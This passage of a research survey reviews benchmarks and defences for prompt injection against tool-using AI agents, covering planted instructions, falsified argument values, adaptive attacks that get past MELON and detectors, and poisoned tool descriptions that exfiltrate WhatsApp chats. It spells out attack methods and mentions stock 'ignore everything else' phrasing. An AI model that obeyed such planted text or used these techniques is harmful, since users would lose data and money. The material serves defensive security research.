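Twenty airline cases are a small sample, the models are old, and CRAFT could read the whole policy, which a company might keep private. The forbidden cancellations went through, so the simulated airline's code must not have enforced the rule. A real airline could have its cancellation function look up the fare and the insurance, much as `change_guests` looked up the price. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model enforces a rule without checks in the code.

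Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026), in *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, tested a cruder attack, in which the user sends one fixed message that poses as an administrator and orders the agent to call a particular function. They used 172 requests and four small open models. Qwen3 obeyed 94 per cent of the time and IBM's Granite 3.2 56 per cent, but its successor, Granite 3.3, never did. A detector that screened users' messages caught all of these attacks and raised no false alarms. Granite 3.3 and the detector were tested against only this one message, so their results may not carry over to attacks like those in CRAFT, where the customers never claimed to be administrators.

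### Hostile content: first results from 2024

Current testing against planted text goes back largely to two benchmarks from 2024. The earlier one, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Each case starts just after the agent has received the poisoned text, and the attack succeeds if the agent then makes the harmful call. If the goal is to steal data, the agent must also send the data to the attacker.

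GPT-4, prompted to use tools, followed the planted instruction in 24 per cent of cases. When the researchers preceded the instruction with a stock phrase telling the model to ignore everything else, the rate rose to 47 per cent. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for function calling followed the instruction in about 7 per cent of cases, with or without the phrase.

Building the benchmark showed how much an attacker's call depends on its arguments. GPT-4 drafted the attacker instructions, and about 30 per cent of the drafts left out a value that the function needed. One told the agent to sell Bitcoin without naming the currency to sell it for. The agent would then ask for the missing detail and the attack would stall, so the researchers filled in these values.

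InjecAgent tests only the moment after the agent reads the hostile text. In AgentDojo the agent has to plan and complete a whole task, which can take up to 18 calls. The planted message in its main test claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do something else first. These were some of the results:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
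| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, but it completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks, and an agent that can't do what its user asks often can't do what an attacker asks either. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Claude 3 Opus was an exception. It completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as GPT-4o when not under attack, and attacks on it succeeded less than a quarter as often.

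Small changes to the attack had large effects. In a comparison of four wordings, the main one succeeded against GPT-4o in 57.7 per cent of cases, ten points more than in the table above, and the other three in less than 6 per cent. A benchmark with only those three would have made GPT-4o look quite safe. Addressing GPT-4o as "Claude" roughly halved the success rate.

The most effective defence in the study made the agent choose the functions it needed before it read any outside text. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent, mainly because many users only wanted the agent to read something, while the attacker wanted it to send something or make a payment. In 17 per cent of cases, though, the functions required for the user's task, such as paying an invoice, were also enough to carry out the attack.

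### Attackers who adjust to the defence

The researchers fixed the wording of all these attacks in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that anyone can build a defence that stops a particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that most people who published defences instead tested them against old collections of attacks, or against automated methods that weren't adapted to the defence.

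Nasr and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly writes several versions of the hostile text, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. The team ran this loop with several kinds of algorithm, and also held an online competition where more than 500 people attacked by hand.

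Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two prompt-based defences, one that marks off text with special symbols and one that repeats the user's request after the outside text. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent.

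The MELON defence runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the outside text rather than the user. The automated attack got past MELON 76 per cent of the time without knowing how it worked. With that knowledge, the attack produced text instructing the model to behave innocently if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

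Four of the defences were detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks. The automated attack beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notices, so a detector can't block them without also blocking genuine notices. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

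On a selected set of scenarios, human competitors succeeded in all of them and the automated search in 69 per cent. The human figure is collective, since a scenario counted as broken if any competitor broke it, but a company whose agent reads the public internet also faces many attackers.

The researchers gave their attackers advantages that a real attacker may lack. For example, the automated attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox may never learn the result. But if the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can open an account and test attacks on their own inbox.

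All 12 defences depend on how some model responds to the attacker's text, so rewording the text could defeat any of them. The study didn't test checks that ignore wording, such as the email comparison Meta promised.

### AgentPI: tasks that depend on what the agent reads

In AgentDojo the attacker usually wants something unrelated to the user's request, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore whatever it reads. That doesn't work if the agent has to act on what it reads. The survey of prompt injection by Wang and colleagues introduces a benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of task in which it does:

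| The user asks the agent to | The attacker's text |
|---|---|
| Call a particular function next | Makes it call a different one |
| Copy a value from something it has read into the next call | Falsifies the value |
| Act only if a condition holds | Invents facts that meet the condition |
| Work something out, such as which client paid most | Asserts a false answer |
| Follow the instructions in a particular document | Adds a harmful instruction to the document |

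AgentPI has 200 cases, ten for each kind of task in each of four environments. Wang and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks leave out tasks in which the agent has to take an argument from outside text. That is a little too strong, since one of AgentDojo's tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file and another is to invite somebody whose email address is on a web page. AgentPI adds an attacker who falsifies the information the task depends on.

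In one of its cases, a user asks the agent to look up what a team dinner cost and send half to a colleague. The attacker has added a false correction to the transaction record with a different total. Suppose the dinner cost 240 euros and the correction puts it at 2,400. The agent should make the first of these calls but makes the second:

```text
transfer_money(recipient = colleague, amount = 120)
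transfer_money(recipient = colleague, amount = 1200)
```

The function, the recipient and the division are all correct, and only *args*[amount] is wrong. A $500 spending limit like Bankr's would block this payment, but it would allow a subtler correction that raised the total to 600 euros and the payment to 300. Only the colleague or an accomplice would profit from this attack, because the extra money goes to the colleague.

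Wang and colleagues tested eight defences. Four only change the text the model receives, for example by marking off outside content or paraphrasing it. These added almost no running time but gave little protection. The other four restrict or check the agent's calls. They include MELON, Progent (Shi and colleagues' system of argument rules), and the method that selects functions in advance.

MELON and Progent cut the attack success rate to nearly zero when the attacker tried to get a different function called or added an instruction to a document. Against false values, false conditions and false calculations, neither did much better than no defence. Both check whether a call is permitted, so they allow a payment to a colleague for half the cost of a dinner even if the cost is false. The near-zero results come from fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten MELON with adaptive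 ones.

Progent also left the agent completing less than 30 per cent of its ordinary tasks, whereas Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss in task completion on AgentDojo. The new tasks may explain the difference, since rules written from the user's request can't account for what a document will contain, but the weaker model may also explain it. The agent took less time with Progent than with no defence, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals. It took about three times as long with Task Shield, which has a second model check that each call serves the user's request, and nearly twice as long with MELON.

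Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the eight defences they tested combined security, usefulness and speed, though the combination may still be possible. They tested the defences only on GPT-4o-mini, which was already old and small when the survey appeared in 2026. A stronger model might have noticed that a "correction" to a bank record was suspicious. They also left out defences that track where each value came from, which seem better suited to dealing with a falsified total.

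The AgentDyn benchmark includes longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that discards every outside instruction will fail some of the tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn to test a model that screens tool calls.

### Scores of current models and what they leave out

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent for robustness against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. If those are the shares of attacks that failed, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded and about one indirect attack in 35. The tests differ, but this looks like great progress since 2024, when a single fixed message worked on GPT-4o about half the time. The direct score may exclude the kind of deception CRAFT used. A customer who lies about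 having insurance doesn't try to override the operator's instructions, so a model that ranks instructions perfectly could still believe the lie.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, gives a less reassuring result. Its agents do long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, while an attacker tries to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate a system. PromptArmor based the attacks on ones it had found in real products, and code checks whether each one succeeded. The company reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has broken. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to find models vulnerable, but its result is compatible with OpenAI's, since a model can resist 97 per cent of the attacks in one collection and still fail against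 a new one.

For the same reason, a ranking of models from one test may not carry over to another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo environments, with attacks entering by two routes, to see whether comparisons between models held up, and concluded that they did not.

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. At 2.87 per cent per attempt, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24, and about a 95 per cent chance in 100. But attempts on the same target usually aren't independent. If every CRAFT conversation had had a separate 70 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would have succeeded in 99 per cent of cases. The actual figure was 85 per cent, because the attack worked almost every time in some cases and never in others.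 An attacker who emails 10,000 people can expect about 287 successes at 2.87 per cent, whether or not the attempts are independent.

A success rate also counts every success equally. In AgentDojo, sending a harmless email on the attacker's behalf scores the same as sending the attacker a security code. GPT-4o's overall rate combined 92 per cent in the Slack environment with zero for one of the travel goals, which was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. That zero is misleading because the scoring rule required both actions, and the agent often did only one. The benchmark could therefore record a failed attack even when the agent had booked the hotel.

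Most benchmarks don't separate a hijacked function from a hijacked argument either. In the simulated bank, `attack_succeeded` returns true if the assistant pays Halden and then makes a second payment to ZK-9914, or if it makes only one payment but to the wrong account. A rule of one payment per request would stop only the first attack. FactAuthBench was built for false values, and MCP Security Bench for attacks through tool descriptions, but AgentDojo's overall score combines both kinds of hijacking.

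Some evidence suggests that agents recover less well from calling a function with a wrong argument than from calling the wrong function. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted a mistake into the record of an agent's earlier steps and measured whether it still finished the task. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, a wrong function made almost no difference, but a wrong argument value lowered the completion rate from 62.7 to 49.7 per cent. GPT-4o's rate fell by only about two points in either case. The experiment tested planted errors rather than attacks, and the models are old. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the wrong function tends to return something obviously irrelevant, while the right function with a wrong value returns an answer that looks normal.

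## Correct function, false value: the FactAuthBench experiments

In every FactAuthBench attack, the agent calls the function its user wanted, but with a value the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China built the benchmark for *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, their November 2026 study of parameter poisoning. With no defence in place, the attack succeeded against a recent open model in 134 of 144 cases. With six of the seven published defences they tried, it still succeeded more than a third of the time.

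### What counts as a successful attack

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when information the attacker controls puts the attacker's intended value into a tool call that the system executes. An attack that fools the agent still fails if a defence blocks the call. The attacker must also lack the authority to set that value, so Halden Plumbing isn't attacking when it sets the total on its own invoice.

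The attacker can write text the agent reads during ordinary work, such as emails, reviews and transaction notes. They may know the user's request and the tool definitions, but they can't change the request, the system prompt, the tools or any protected record, such as a saved payee's account number.

### The 144 cases

FactAuthBench extends AgentDojo and uses its four settings: banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each case pairs a clean run and an attacked run of the same task.

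Without a defence, the open model Qwen3.6-27B completed 130 of the 144 clean tasks (90.28 per cent) but only 5 of the 144 attacked tasks (3.47 per cent). The attack succeeded in 134 of them (93.06 per cent). GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 118 clean tasks and 40 attacked ones, and the attack succeeded in 83 (57.64 per cent).

The older model, GPT-4o, resisted better, with 51 fewer successful attacks. Cases where it failed the task explain only part of the difference. If no case counts as both a completed task and a successful attack, the difference consists of 35 more tasks that GPT-4o completed properly and 16 more in which neither the user nor the attacker succeeded.

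AgentDojo has relatively few attacks of this kind. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) divides the AgentDojo attacks it uses into 524 that need a different tool and 85 that keep the intended tool but change a sensitive argument. A defence that ignored arguments could still stop 86 per cent of these attacks.

### Why defences against planted commands miss false values

Spotlighting marks outside text, for instance by replacing every space with a special character, and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) reported that it cut the success rate of attacks that ordered the model to reply with a single keyword from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. On FactAuthBench, the attack still succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B with spotlighting in 100 of 144 cases (69.44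 per cent). A false address in a hotel review contains no instruction for the model to ignore, and the model is supposed to use the marked text as information. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, did slightly worse, probably because the agent was already trying to do what the user asked.

MELON, the defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request, depends on an assumption about what an attack does. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, assume that in a successful attack the agent's next action depends almost entirely on what it has read. In simplified form,

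P(action | request, text read) ≈ P(action | text read)

Parameter poisoning violates this assumption. The agent makes a payment because the user asked for one, and takes only the account number from the attacker. In the second run, the agent has no reason to pay anybody, so MELON finds no matching call and allows the payment from the first run. The attack succeeded in 114 cases.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also runs the agent twice, but before the second run a language model softens the outside text by rewriting code-like structures as prose and commands as third-person statements. If the agent then proposes an equivalent call, AttriGuard executes the original. The rewriting is designed to preserve facts. In one of the paper's examples, a snippet with the amount 100 and the recipient X becomes a sentence saying that the amount is 100 and the recipient is X. A false recipient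 would survive in the same way, and the two calls would match.

No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard in its designers' AgentDojo tests, but 106 of 144 succeeded on FactAuthBench with Qwen3.6-27B. He et al. exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content completely determine a critical argument. That exclusion doesn't cover a case where a traveller asks for a hotel's address and gets the one a reviewer gave.

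*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the tools before the agent reads anything from outside, but leaves unknown arguments blank and fills them from tool responses. The paper recognises that a planted instruction could still change the account in a payment the user had requested. Its remedy is to let the agent make a fake call that appears to carry out the planted instruction, so that the agent treats the instruction as completed and returns to the user's task. This remedy does not apply to a false fact, which contains no instruction for the agent to pretend to follow.

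With IPIGuard, the attack succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B in 69 cases, about half as many as without it. Against GPT-4o it succeeded in 97 cases, 14 more than with no defence. Wang and colleagues don't explain this increase. With a fixed plan, the agent may fill in a missing parameter with whatever value it finds in the text, when it might otherwise have looked further or stopped.

DRIFT did better because it checks arguments as well as tools. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a checklist for each call. In an example from *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, so a call that books London to New York fails the check. But the checklist can specify a value only if the request states it. Otherwise it can at most specify where the value should come from. This may be why 57 attacks (39.58 per cent) still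 succeeded.

CaMeL, which enforces strict rules on how data flows, let one attack through (0.69 per cent) but completed only 63 clean tasks (43.75 per cent). The table gives the number of cases out of 144. Its last two rows show AuthorityFlow, the defence Wang and colleagues designed for this attack, with and without a step that repairs blocked calls.

| Defence | Successful attacks, Qwen3.6-27B | Clean tasks completed, Qwen3.6-27B | Attacked tasks completed, Qwen3.6-27B | Successful attacks, GPT-4o |
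|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 (93.06%) | 130 (90.28%) | 5 (3.47%) | 83 (57.64%) |
| MELON | 114 (79.17%) | 125 (86.81%) | 4 (2.78%) | 62 (43.06%) |
| AttriGuard | 106 (73.61%) | 124 (86.11%) | 21 (14.58%) | 67 (46.53%) |
| Sandwiching | 104 (72.22%) | 132 (91.67%) | 30 (20.83%) | 75 (52.08%) |
| Spotlighting | 100 (69.44%) | 133 (92.36%) | 37 (25.69%) | 86 (59.72%) |
| IPIGuard | 69 (47.92%) | 102 (70.83%) | 24 (16.67%) | 97 (67.36%) |
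| DRIFT | 57 (39.58%) | 124 (86.11%) | 64 (44.44%) | 54 (37.50%) |
| CaMeL | 1 (0.69%) | 63 (43.75%) | 42 (29.17%) | 3 (2.08%) |
| AuthorityFlow | 13 (9.03%) | 119 (82.64%) | 39 (27.08%) | 8 (5.56%) |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 13 (9.03%) | 122 (84.72%) | 84 (58.33%) | 8 (5.56%) |

### How AuthorityFlow checks a value

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a hotel review that supplies a false location. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to put a stay at the Hotel Linden in her calendar, with the hotel's address. The agent looks up the hotel and receives a record with an address field, 14 Mill Lane, and several reviews. One review claims that the hotel has moved to 9 Harbour Street, and the agent proposes this call:

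```json
{
  "name": "create_calendar_event",
  "arguments": {"title": "Hotel Linden", "location": "9 Harbour Street"}
}
```

AuthorityFlow splits what the agent has read into source spans, pieces of text that share an origin and that the same people can change. The address field is one span and each review is another. AuthorityFlow uses the tool's definition and the structure of its output to rate each span's general authority as high, low or unknown. The address field gets a high rating because the booking system maintains it, and the reviews get a low one because any guest can write them. A review still gets a low rating if its writer claims to be from the hotel's management.

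AuthorityFlow also determines which spans may supply each fact for this request. Here the hotel's address may come from the address field but not from the reviews. If the traveller had asked for the café that guests recommend most, its name could come from the reviews. AuthorityFlow then freezes these permissions so nothing can change them later to justify a value the agent has already chosen.

When the agent proposes the call, AuthorityFlow traces each important argument back to the facts it depends on and the text that supports them. 9 Harbour Street depends on one fact, the hotel's address, and the only evidence for it is the review. If the traveller also wanted to record the cost of three nights at 90 euros a night, the number 270 might not appear anywhere in the record, and the trace would need both the nightly price and the length of the stay.

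The last step checks each fact *f* against its evidence *E*:

*V*(*f*) = *S*(*E*, *f*) ∧ *A*(*E*, *f*)

*S* is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, and *A* is 1 if every span in the evidence has permission to settle it. Otherwise they are 0. The symbol ∧ means "and", so *V* is 1 only if *S* and *A* are both 1. An argument passes only if *V* is 1 for every fact behind it. The review supports 9 Harbour Street, so *S* is 1, but it has no permission to settle the address, so *A* is 0 and AuthorityFlow blocks the call. If the trace had cited the address field as evidence for 9 Harbour Street, *A* would be 1 and *S* would be 0. Only 14 Mill Lane passes both tests.

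This reduced successful attacks on Qwen3.6-27B from 134 to 13 (9.03 per cent), and the agent completed 119 clean tasks (82.64 per cent), 11 fewer than with no defence. But blocking the call doesn't put the right address in the calendar, and under attack the agent completed only 39 tasks (27.08 per cent), compared with 64 for DRIFT. In at least 92 of the 144 attacked runs, both the user's task and the attack failed.

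The repair step, which Wang and colleagues call purification, uses the result of the failed check to propose another value. The new value must pass the same check before the call runs. For the hotel, a successful repair would replace the false address with 14 Mill Lane. Repair raised the number of attacked tasks completed to 84 (58.33 per cent), while successful attacks stayed at 13. Wang and colleagues treat repair as optional, but a real product would probably need it, because otherwise anybody who can post a review could stop the agent from saving a hotel's address.

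### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues also removed one part of AuthorityFlow at a time and repeated the tests on Qwen3.6-27B, without repair:

| Part removed | Successful attacks | Clean tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 (9.03%) | 119 (82.64%) | 39 (27.08%) |
| Check on the source's permission | 90 (62.50%) | 125 (86.81%) | 31 (21.53%) |
| Check that the evidence supports the fact | 41 (28.47%) | 121 (84.03%) | 33 (22.92%) |
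| Permissions that depend on the request | 11 (7.64%) | 86 (59.72%) | 39 (27.08%) |
| Tracing through intermediate facts | 17 (11.81%) | 82 (56.94%) | 20 (13.89%) |

The permission check provides most of the security. Without that check, the hotel review would pass because it supports the false address. The support check matters less but still stops a fair number of attacks, presumably ones in which the verifier would otherwise accept a trusted span that doesn't contain the value.

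The other two parts mainly preserve usefulness. If AuthorityFlow gives each source a fixed level of trust regardless of the request, it blocks the traveller who wants the reviewers' favourite café. Without tracing, it can't account for a value such as 270 euros. With either part removed, AuthorityFlow completed over 30 fewer clean tasks. Successful attacks fell by two in one case and rose by four in the other, differences small enough to be chance.

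ToolFence provides independent evidence that checking arguments matters. It ties each sensitive argument to an exact value in the user's request or to the output of a particular tool. Li and colleagues removed these ties and tested the system with Llama-3.3-70B on ASB, a benchmark that includes planted text and poisoned memory. The attack success rate rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose by less than one percentage point.

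### How strong the evidence is

Wang and colleagues' two main claims are that existing defences miss parameter poisoning and that AuthorityFlow mostly stops it. The first claim has good outside support. MELON and Progent did little against false values on AgentPI, which another team built. In ToolFence's tests, a filter that only restricts tools was noticeably weaker against attacks that kept the intended tool.

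The claim about AuthorityFlow depends on one benchmark by the same team. Wang and colleagues decided which sources had authority in each test case, and they also designed the defence that has to identify those sources. Another team might decide differently, particularly when a request is vague. The sample is also fairly small. If the 144 cases were a random sample of such attacks, 13 successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 5 and 15 per cent.

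The comparison also leaves out the closest alternatives. PACT, from *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), already checked each argument separately in May 2026. It lets a web page supply the body of an email but not the recipient. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang and Li, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which uses the user's request alone to work out which sources each argument should have, then compares them with the actual sources. Testing AuthorityFlow against both systems would show whether request-dependent permissions are better than simpler per-argument rules.

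#### An attacker who targets the verifier

The study tests no attacks adapted to AuthorityFlow. The planted text is designed to fool the agent, not the second language model that does AuthorityFlow's checking. That second model is still exposed to hostile text, because it has to read the review to judge whether the review supports the address. *ActGuard* (2026) does test attacks on the verifier, using planted text containing instructions to ignore its rules and label the passage harmless.

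Wang and colleagues argue that planted content can't tamper with the permissions, because AuthorityFlow freezes them before it checks any values. Freezing prevents later changes, but AuthorityFlow sets the permissions for spans taken from tool output, which may already contain the attacker's text. If the model that sets them reads the content of each span as well as its field name, a cleverly written review might influence its own permissions. A rule that reviews always have low authority would be harder to influence, but it would block the request for the café.

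#### A language model as judge

The results depend heavily on which model is the verifier. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, 13 attacks succeeded when the same model was also the verifier, 22 (15.28 per cent) when GPT-4o was, and 35 (24.31 per cent) when Llama-3.3-70B was. The agent completed 119 clean tasks with Qwen3.6-27B as the verifier, 109 with GPT-4o and 90 with Llama-3.3-70B.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between agent and verifier may be partly responsible, but their main results cast doubt on this. Qwen3.6-27B was also the default verifier for the GPT-4o agent, and successful attacks on that mismatched pair fell from 83 to 8, about the same proportion as for the matched pair. Qwen3.6-27B may be better at verifying than the two older models, in which case a stronger verifier could improve on the published results. Running it would also take time and money, and the study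 doesn't report how much of either.

Real tools may be harder to judge than the benchmark's. PACT also infers each argument's role and the source of its value automatically. On 20 real MCP tools, Fan and colleagues found that it identified the role correctly 87.1 per cent of the time and the source 77.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues report only how the whole task ended, not how often AuthorityFlow's permissions or traces were correct. Deterministic labels, which code attaches to data as it arrives, would remove some of this guesswork.

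#### False values from trusted sources

FactAuthBench doesn't test what happens when a trusted source supplies the wrong value, because its attacker can't alter protected records. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built 50 such cases for *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In one, the user asks the agent to send a summary to her manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check based only on the source accepted the wrong value in all 50 cases. Their system, IntentFlow, compares each value with a list of what the user authorised, and it blocked all 50.

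AuthorityFlow might catch the legal team's address, because the directory doesn't support the claim that it belongs to the manager. But if the directory still listed a former manager, that person's address would pass both tests. IntentFlow's perfect score should also be discounted somewhat, because Ameur and colleagues wrote the cases and gave the system a correct list of what the user had authorised. In a separate test of endpoints (the addresses of online services), IntentFlow blocked all 30 attacks but allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests.

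Sometimes the false value is in the request itself. In one AgentDojo task, the user gives the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. In a test of its permissions, ToolFence accepted five unauthorised calls out of 285, all from this task. A system that trusts the user's words has no basis for blocking the payment.

#### What the attacker has to know

An and colleagues thought attacks that reuse the intended tool were less feasible in practice, because an attacker rarely knows what the user will ask for. Wang and colleagues allow the attacker to know the request, which makes it easier to plant a suitable value, so the success rates they report may overstate the risk from an attacker who has to guess the request. But some false values need little guessing, since a wrong address in a hotel review could mislead anyone who looks up that hotel.

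Other recent benchmarks make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) limits attackers to what someone in their role would know. For example, a supplier knows its own dealings with a company but not the exact task an employee has given the company's agent. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives the program that writes its attacks the user's request, the original context and an example of an acceptable result. Running AuthorityFlow on both would show how much its results depend on the attacker's knowledge.

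#### Models that nobody tested

The study reports results for two agents, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-4o, neither of which is a leading model of 2026. It also lists Llama-3.3-70B as an agent but reports results for it only as a verifier. A stronger model may be more likely to detect that a review and an address field disagree, and to use the field. It may also be more likely to read every review and use what it finds.

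## Tool descriptions written to change the arguments

FactAuthBench's attacker can plant a false value in an email or a review but can't alter any tool. But many agents use tools from outside MCP servers, whose operators write the tool descriptions. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that such a description can change the arguments an agent passes to another server's tool.

Invariant, a security company, connected an agent to two servers. A trusted one could list the user's WhatsApp chats and send messages. A hostile one offered a single tool, which returned a random fact of the day. Its description contained instructions about the trusted server's `send_message` function: the agent was to replace the recipient with the attacker's number and add the user's recent chats to the text. If the user asked the agent to say hi to Tom, it made the second of these calls instead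 of the first:

```text
send_message(recipient = Tom,      message = "Hi")
send_message(recipient = attacker, message = "Hi" + recent chats)
```

The attack didn't require the agent to call the fact-of-the-day tool, so running the hostile server in a sandbox would not have helped.

Some applications show a tool's description when the user first approves it. Invariant's server gave a harmless description at first and switched to the hostile one the second time it started, and the applications did not report the change. The applications asked the user to approve each message, but the approval window showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", with the added chats out of view past the right edge.

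Invariant also tried the attack without a hostile server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions. The original wording failed, but an adapted version leaked the user's contacts. Invariant suggests that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool output. It reported no success rate for either version and sells products that defend against such attacks. A week earlier, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had named the technique "tool poisoning" and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the providers affected.

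### What the model reads before the request

The definitions from every connected server are already in the model's context when the user's request arrives. If *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the descriptions and *q* is the request, the first call is

*c* = *M*(*d*₁, …, *dₙ*, *q*)

and both the function and its arguments depend on all the descriptions, even those of unrelated tools. If an attacker rewrites a weather tool's description to redirect the bank assistant's payments, the schema of `send_payment` and the bank's code stay as they were, so a call with the attacker's account number passes schema validation.

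A poisoned tool description is present at every step of every run, whereas poisoned task content, such as a forged invoice, affects only the runs in which the agent reads it. It also makes sense for the model to follow a poisoned description, because descriptions exist to explain how to use tools.

### Getting a tool chosen

An attacker who wants the agent to call their tool has to compete with other tools. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider in a tool marketplace who can edit a tool's name and description but not its schema. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new name and description, the provider measures how often an agent picks the tool, and the model uses that figure to write the next version.

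The researchers took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, and found five tools for each. An agent with no preference would choose each tool 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the average share of requests for which the agent chose the attacker's tool with its original description, after ToolTweak, and with a fixed passage of promotional claims added to the description.

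| Model | Original | ToolTweak | Fixed promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed text did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, even though ToolTweak's figures come from its best round. So the automated search matters less than the finding that promotional descriptions influence which tools models choose. Two defences made the agents' choices more even: paraphrasing every description, and discarding text to which a language model assigned low probability.

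Honest providers also write descriptions to attract users. If all five weather tools work, the user loses little when the agent picks the one with the most boastful description. In *Breaking MCP with Function Hijacking Attacks*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and colleagues (2026) went further and made models call a function that didn't suit the request. In one of their examples, the agent should list the channels in a Slack workspace but posts a message instead.

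Researchers tested an attack that changes only the target function's description, adding tokens chosen using the model's internal calculations. They ran it on five open models with requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where each request comes with two to four functions, one of which is correct. When they tailored the description to a single request, the attack succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time. Across four models, a description tailored to a set of requests worked on 62.5 to 81.9 per cent of new requests.

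Function hijacking succeeded only 11.2 to 27.6 per cent of the time when used on a model other than the one it was made for. Attackers can't access the internals of most commercial models, so they would have to rely on this kind of transfer. Function hijacking therefore looks like a smaller threat to those models than ToolTweak, which needs only usage figures.

Plain-language tool descriptions can still manipulate stronger models. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebMCP, a protocol through which websites offer tools to visiting agents. The attacker controls a third-party script on the site, such as an advertising component, and uses it to add a malicious tool. When the description presented that tool as a necessary step, GPT-5.4 called it and leaked data in 78 per cent of runs, Gemini in 62 per cent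 and Claude in 38 per cent. The agents still completed the user's task 81 per cent of the time, so a victim would often see nothing wrong.

Replacing a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name worked in at least 94 per cent of runs on average, but the agents then finished fewer than one task in five, which a user would probably notice. A very long description padded with statements about regulatory compliance worked in 72 per cent of runs on Gemini but never on Claude.

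Lee and colleagues also tested a flag that marks a tool as read-only. When the malicious tool had a neutral description and no flag, no model called it. Setting the flag without changing the description raised the average call rate to 87 per cent. The models treated the flag as evidence of safety, even though the tool itself supplies it.

### Asking for an argument the tool doesn't need

When an agent calls a tool, the tool's owner receives whatever the model puts in the arguments. A dishonest owner can add parameters for information the tool doesn't need. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, call these out-of-scope parameters. In their example, a tool that looks up national parks also has a parameter for the name of the language model calling it.

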